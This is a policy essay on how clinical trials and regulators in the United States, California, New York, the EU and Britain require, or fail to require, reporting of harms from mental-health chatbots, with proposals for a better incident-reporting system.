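A product's name is not enough to identify what people used. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a 2026 study of answers about vitamin D, notes that the same chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time. Under CHART, researchers should report the model's name, version and date of release or last update. Trial reports should also give the company's standing instructions to the model, any filter on its replies and whether it could remember earlier conversations, since each can change what a distressed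 user reads.

Companies update their products often, and an update during a trial can change the risk. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that authors report important changes, with their dates and reasons. Authors have a poor record of reporting changes. In two comparisons covering 150 trials, many articles had different main outcomes from those in the trial's plan, and none mentioned the change.

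Suppose the company in the invented trial replaced the model halfway through, and six of the eight serious events in the chatbot group happened after the change. A combined total would not show this, so the authors should report the events and weeks of use for each version. They should also report the control group's events over the same dates, in case something else changed at the same time.

Output failures belong in a separate table with their own totals. The table should include the number of replies checked, because twelve unsafe replies are 0.02% of 60,000 but 2% of 600. Authors should also state who checked the replies, by what rules, and how many users received the unsafe ones, since all twelve could have gone to one person. If any of those users later had an adverse event, authors should report that, with the dates.

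Readers also need to know how much human help the chatbot had. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered at least one automatic safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none met the study's threshold for a telephone call. A clinic could use this information to estimate the staff time it would need, at least for users at low risk. As with Therabot, though, the results apply to a chatbot with a clinician available.

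Researchers also need to count a chatbot's automatic safety responses. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a chatbot, Clare R, that blocks further use and directs people to crisis services when it detects a safety concern. Unless researchers count the people it blocks, those people could appear in the results as users who lost interest.

CHART asks researchers to publish all the chatbot's replies. That is reasonable when researchers wrote the questions, but in a trial the replies could reveal patients' private troubles. A team can instead publish the rules it used to check replies, the number of failures of each kind, and a few examples reworded so that nobody can recognise the patient.

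## Reporting harms to regulators and the public

If a company never runs a trial, there is no trial paper in which to report its product's harms, so the public learns of them only if the company volunteers the information, a court uncovers it, or a law requires a report. As of December 2026, the strictest reporting laws cover medical devices and a few extreme dangers from the most powerful AI models. The chatbots that most people in distress use largely fall outside both categories.

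### Devices and wellness products in the United States

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness. A maker that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must usually tell the FDA within 30 days, and the FDA publishes the report with personal details removed. The maker of a wellness app has no such duty, even if its users are as ill as those of a medical device.

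On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Millions of people were already confiding in one such tool, ChatGPT. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by then, but no generative AI device for a mental-health condition, so the committee was advising on a kind of device that nobody could yet legally sell.

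The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee said developers should include adverse events in their statistical analysis and, after release, keep collecting the same kinds of evidence as before. It also doubted that waiting lists were ideal control groups. For children, it wanted adverse events monitored both in trials and in ordinary use, and a clearer line between wellness products and medical care.

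Members of the public disagreed about that line. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, called the distinction flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that existing FDA rules already cover the main risks of such products. The law could require the maker of a stress-relief app to report an overdose without requiring a full device review. Hull may be right that such an app doesn't need the review, but that doesn't justify exempting its maker from reporting.

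On 18 August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that includes a section on monitoring them after release. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and that the FDA uses it mainly to ask 26 questions. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), one idea in the paper is that manufacturers may have to monitor both their own software and the general model it runs on. This matters for a therapy chatbot built on another company's model, because an update by that company could change what patients read.

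The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter. It also insists that "device" should not include software outside the legal definition, which would leave the regulatory status of general-purpose chatbots unchanged. Moen's *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (2026), a page on a wellness app's website, counted 1,614 authorised AI devices in late September, none of which was a generative AI product for mental health.

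### State laws on companion chatbots

California's first law on the subject, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition, since it remembers users and many of them confide in it. But an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, so a company could dispute that the law covers ChatGPT.

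From 1 July 2027, operators must send a yearly report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must describe the operator's procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts and say how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and it may not include any other information.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. Suppose two companies each have 20,000 conversations a year with users who are thinking about suicide, and both refer the user to a helpline whenever they detect this. One detects 16,000 of these conversations and the other detects 4,000. The second company will look four times safer because its detection is worse. The report also omits the number of users, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

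An earlier draft, described in another analysis for the California Legislature, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up suicide first. The second figure would have counted possible output failures, which are what a developer most needs to fix. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but doesn't require them to report the measurements.

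California added stricter rules for children in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it. Most of the law's duties start on 1 July 2027. Lecher (2026) writes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires less. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

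Adam's Law also requires operators to let other people, such as parents and teachers, report incidents to them directly, and requires the state's Attorney General to open a channel for public complaints by 2028. If an operator knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, but it does not have to tell the state.

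The public will see little of this information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a draft from the summer that would have let people who reported an incident see other reports, and would have required the Attorney General to publish an annual report. The final law includes neither provision. Independent auditors will check operators' compliance from 2029, but the public will get only a high-level summary of each audit.

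New York also has an AI companion law, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists among the first in the country. Operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but they do not have to report how often they use it.

Two other state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, do require incident reports, but for different dangers. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), they cover only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. These developers must report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. One user's suicide after months of conversation would not normally qualify.

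### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Makers of "high-risk" AI systems report to national authorities under Article 73, and companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the two sets of reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

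The Article 73 reports will also come later than planned. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A chatbot is not high-risk just because it is a companion product, so many companion chatbots may never have to report under Article 73.

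EU medical-device law already requires manufacturers to report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health. The deadlines in Great Britain are similar, and wellness products fall outside the device rules there too. Patients and clinicians can report device problems to the British regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card website.

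This table brings the rules together.

| Rule | Products covered | What the company reports | To whom and how soon | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Software intended to diagnose or treat illness | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | FDA, usually within 30 days | Individual reports, without personal details |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals, safety procedures | Office of Suicide Prevention, yearly from July 2027 | The data from each report |
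| California Adam's Law | Companion chatbots open to children | Summary of a safety audit | Attorney General, within 30 business days of the audit; first audits due by 2029 | A high-level summary |
| New York companion law | Companion chatbots | No count of harms | Nobody | The company's notices to users |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches, loss of control | State authorities, within days | No duty to publish incidents |
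| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authority, within 15 days, or ten for a death; postponed | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office, without undue delay | No duty to publish |
| EU and British device rules | Software intended to treat illness | Serious incidents | National authority, within 15 days, or ten for a death | Safety notices, if the manufacturer has to correct the product |

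If Dartmouth's researchers sold Therabot as a treatment to a few thousand Americans, they would have to report each suspected serious injury to the FDA. OpenAI, with more than a billion weekly users, has no such duty for ChatGPT. It may have to file the yearly count required by California's SB 243 and send incident reports to the EU's AI Office, but neither would give the American public an account of individual cases.

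Medical device rules also miss some harms because they concentrate on serious events. A therapy chatbot that made half its users lose an hour of sleep a night might never trigger a report.

### What a reporting system has to settle

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for California's governor, covers AI in general, but its framework suits mental-health products well. Designers of a reporting system have to decide which events count, what each report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the information.

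Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a small set of tightly defined harms and expanding it after reviewing the reports. Systems in other fields have sometimes required so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. For chatbots, the first list could contain deaths, hospital care after self-harm, and new clinician-diagnosed psychosis or mania among people who had used the product in the month before the event. As in a trial report, the company should include these events whatever it thinks caused them.

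A list this short would miss new kinds of harm. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Relatives and clinicians should be able to report too.

Each report should contain the dates, the product and model version, the user's age group, what happened, and how the company found out. It should also include whether the user had shown signs of danger in earlier conversations, and what the chatbot replied. The agency will also need the number of active users, which companies can supply separately every few months.

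Reports should go to someone who can act on them. California's yearly counts go to a suicide prevention office, which has relevant expertise but does not enforce the law. The Attorney General can take operators to court but may have no psychiatrists on staff. Bommasani and colleagues recommend sharing reports among agencies with the relevant knowledge and powers. They also think agencies could pass anonymised findings to other developers, so that they can fix a fault before it hurts their users.

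### Drugs, devices and vaccines

Health authorities have decades of experience with such systems. The three main American ones all combine compulsory and voluntary reports.

| System | Who must report | Who may report |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs (FAERS) | Drug companies | Clinicians, patients and relatives |
| Devices (MAUDE) | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | Clinicians, patients and relatives |
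| Vaccines (VAERS) | Manufacturers, and health workers for certain events | Anyone |

All three publish data but miss many cases. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even when reporting is a legal duty, as it is for reactions to vaccines.

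Under-reporting makes the totals hard to interpret. Sixty reports represent 1,000 cases if people report 6% of them, but 2,000 if they report 3%, and usually nobody knows the true percentage. Reporting systems are useful for noticing something unexpected, such as a cluster of the same rare illness after one vaccine. Researchers then use medical records to compare people who had the vaccine with people who did not.

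The second step would be harder for chatbots, because health records usually show who received a vaccine and on what day, but rarely mention the use of a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much a product is used. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database of news reports for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 entries each represented many conversations, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, so the estimated number of cases for that year ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000.

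The rise from two entries to 12 could mean that chatbots became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that journalists took more interest. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately, then comparing their trends. If reported harm doubles while conversations triple, harm per conversation has fallen by a third, provided people are as likely to report harm as before. This is hard to check, particularly after a famous lawsuit. Where the data are too poor for this comparison, Mengesha and colleagues advise saying so and making no estimate.

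### Objections to compulsory reports

Developers could fairly object that a public database would fill with unproven accusations, some of them wrong, and that a journalist may quote the total as though every case were established. The agency can reduce these problems by labelling reports as suspected harms, removing duplicates and publishing the number of users beside the number of reports. Chatbot cases are also easier to check than most drug reactions, because a transcript may exist.

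A law that required a separate report on every user who showed signs of risk would still overwhelm any agency. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, more than a million ChatGPT users a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Companies should report individual cases only when something serious has happened, and send totals for the rest, along with the error rates of the software that counted them.

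Privacy is a stronger objection, because conversations with a companion can be more intimate than a medical file. SB 243 bans personal information from its reports, which is easy when the report is only a count. Individual reports carry more risk, since a date, an age and a town may identify a teenager whose death was in the news. The public version could give only the month and an age group. The company could keep the full conversation, as Adam's Law already requires in some cases, and hand it over only to an investigator with legal grounds to see it.

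The American Innovators Network, which opposed Adam's Law, thought the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the committee's analysis. The final law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032, which may exclude a large share of companion makers. An analysis for the California Legislature cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, but reports that there is no objective count of the operators in California.

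Exempting small companies from audits is reasonable, because an audit costs money even when nothing has gone wrong. The case for exempting them from reporting a death is much weaker because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a company bears the cost of a report only when there is an event to report. The company does need a way to learn of such events, and a monitored email address for families would be a start.

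Reporting also costs governments money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory cyberattack reporting in the United States will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they believe the benefits far exceed the cost. A system for serious mental-health events would be much smaller, but an agency should collect reports only if it can afford to read them.

### Protecting companies that report early

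The hardest objection to answer is that compulsory reporting may discourage companies from looking for harm. Adam's Law, for example, requires operators to preserve conversations after a child's death or serious self-harm, but this duty depends on what the operator "knows". A company that follows up users who suddenly stop using its product will learn of more deaths, take on more duties and create more evidence for lawsuits against it than one that doesn't.

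Companies might report more harms if they received some protection for doing so. In American aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially, and limited immunity from enforcement encourages them to report. The comparison is imperfect because a report about a chatbot may concern a child who has died, whereas a near miss in aviation usually leaves no victim to compensate.

The protection should therefore cover the act of reporting, not the harm itself. For example, the law could exempt a company that reports within 15 days from penalties for having missed earlier warning signs, and bar anyone from using the report in court as an admission of fault. The family could still sue and obtain the conversations. A company that had known for months without reporting would get no protection.

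Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned at the FDA's meeting that companies might use a device's authorisation to shield themselves from people the device had harmed. A badly drafted protection for early reports could have the same effect.

As another incentive, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers who test a product thoroughly before release and publish a summary could be exempt from some compulsory reports. That would be a mistake for serious psychiatric harm. An ordinary trial is too small to detect a doubling of suicide attempts, so the exemption would remove reports of the harms that testing is least likely to detect.

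Protection would still not make companies look for harms they prefer not to know about. The law would have to require those companies to actively collect information on harms, for example through a yearly survey of current and former users with published questions.

### One overdose under two legal systems

Suppose that on 6 March 2028 a 16-year-old boy tells a companion app that he plans to take an overdose that night. The company's software flags the message, and the app offers to connect him to a crisis line. He ignores the offer, takes the overdose and spends three days in hospital. A week later, his mother, whose account is not linked to his, finds the conversation and writes to the company.

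| Stage | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The app detects the threat | The company must offer a direct connection to a crisis line, which it did | Nothing has happened yet that counts as a serious incident |
| The mother writes to the company | The company should keep the conversation for at least three years, but need not tell the state | The app's maker has no AI Act report to file unless the app is high-risk; the supplier of the underlying model may have to tell the AI Office |
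| The mother contacts the authorities | She can complain to the Attorney General | She can complain to a national authority if she thinks the company broke the AI Act |
| The public record | In 2029, the company's yearly report includes one more crisis referral | Nothing that the law requires |

In California, the public learns of the overdose only if the family sues or talks to a journalist. The 2029 figures include one referral for the boy, just as they would if he had closed the app and gone to bed. If the software had missed his message, the figures would not include that referral, and the company's record would look slightly better.

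Even the duty to keep the conversation is less certain than the table shows. It applies when the company has warned a parent, or knows of the self-harm "based on the child user's conversations". In this case, the company learned of the overdose from the mother's letter. A court might decide that this is enough, but the company's lawyer could argue that it isn't.

In the EU, the supplier of the model can report only what it knows, and it may never hear about the boy if the app's maker doesn't pass on the letter.

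The result would be different if the maker had sold the same app as a treatment for depression. In the EU, it would have had to report the overdose to a national device authority within 10 or 15 days if there was a reasonable possibility that the app had contributed. In the United States, the FDA would have received a report within about 30 days and published it. An entry for the companion app could be just as short:

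> In March 2028, a user aged 16 to 17 of a companion app running model version 4.1 received hospital care after an overdose. The user had stated a plan the same day, and the app offered a crisis line. A parent reported the event. The cause has not been established.
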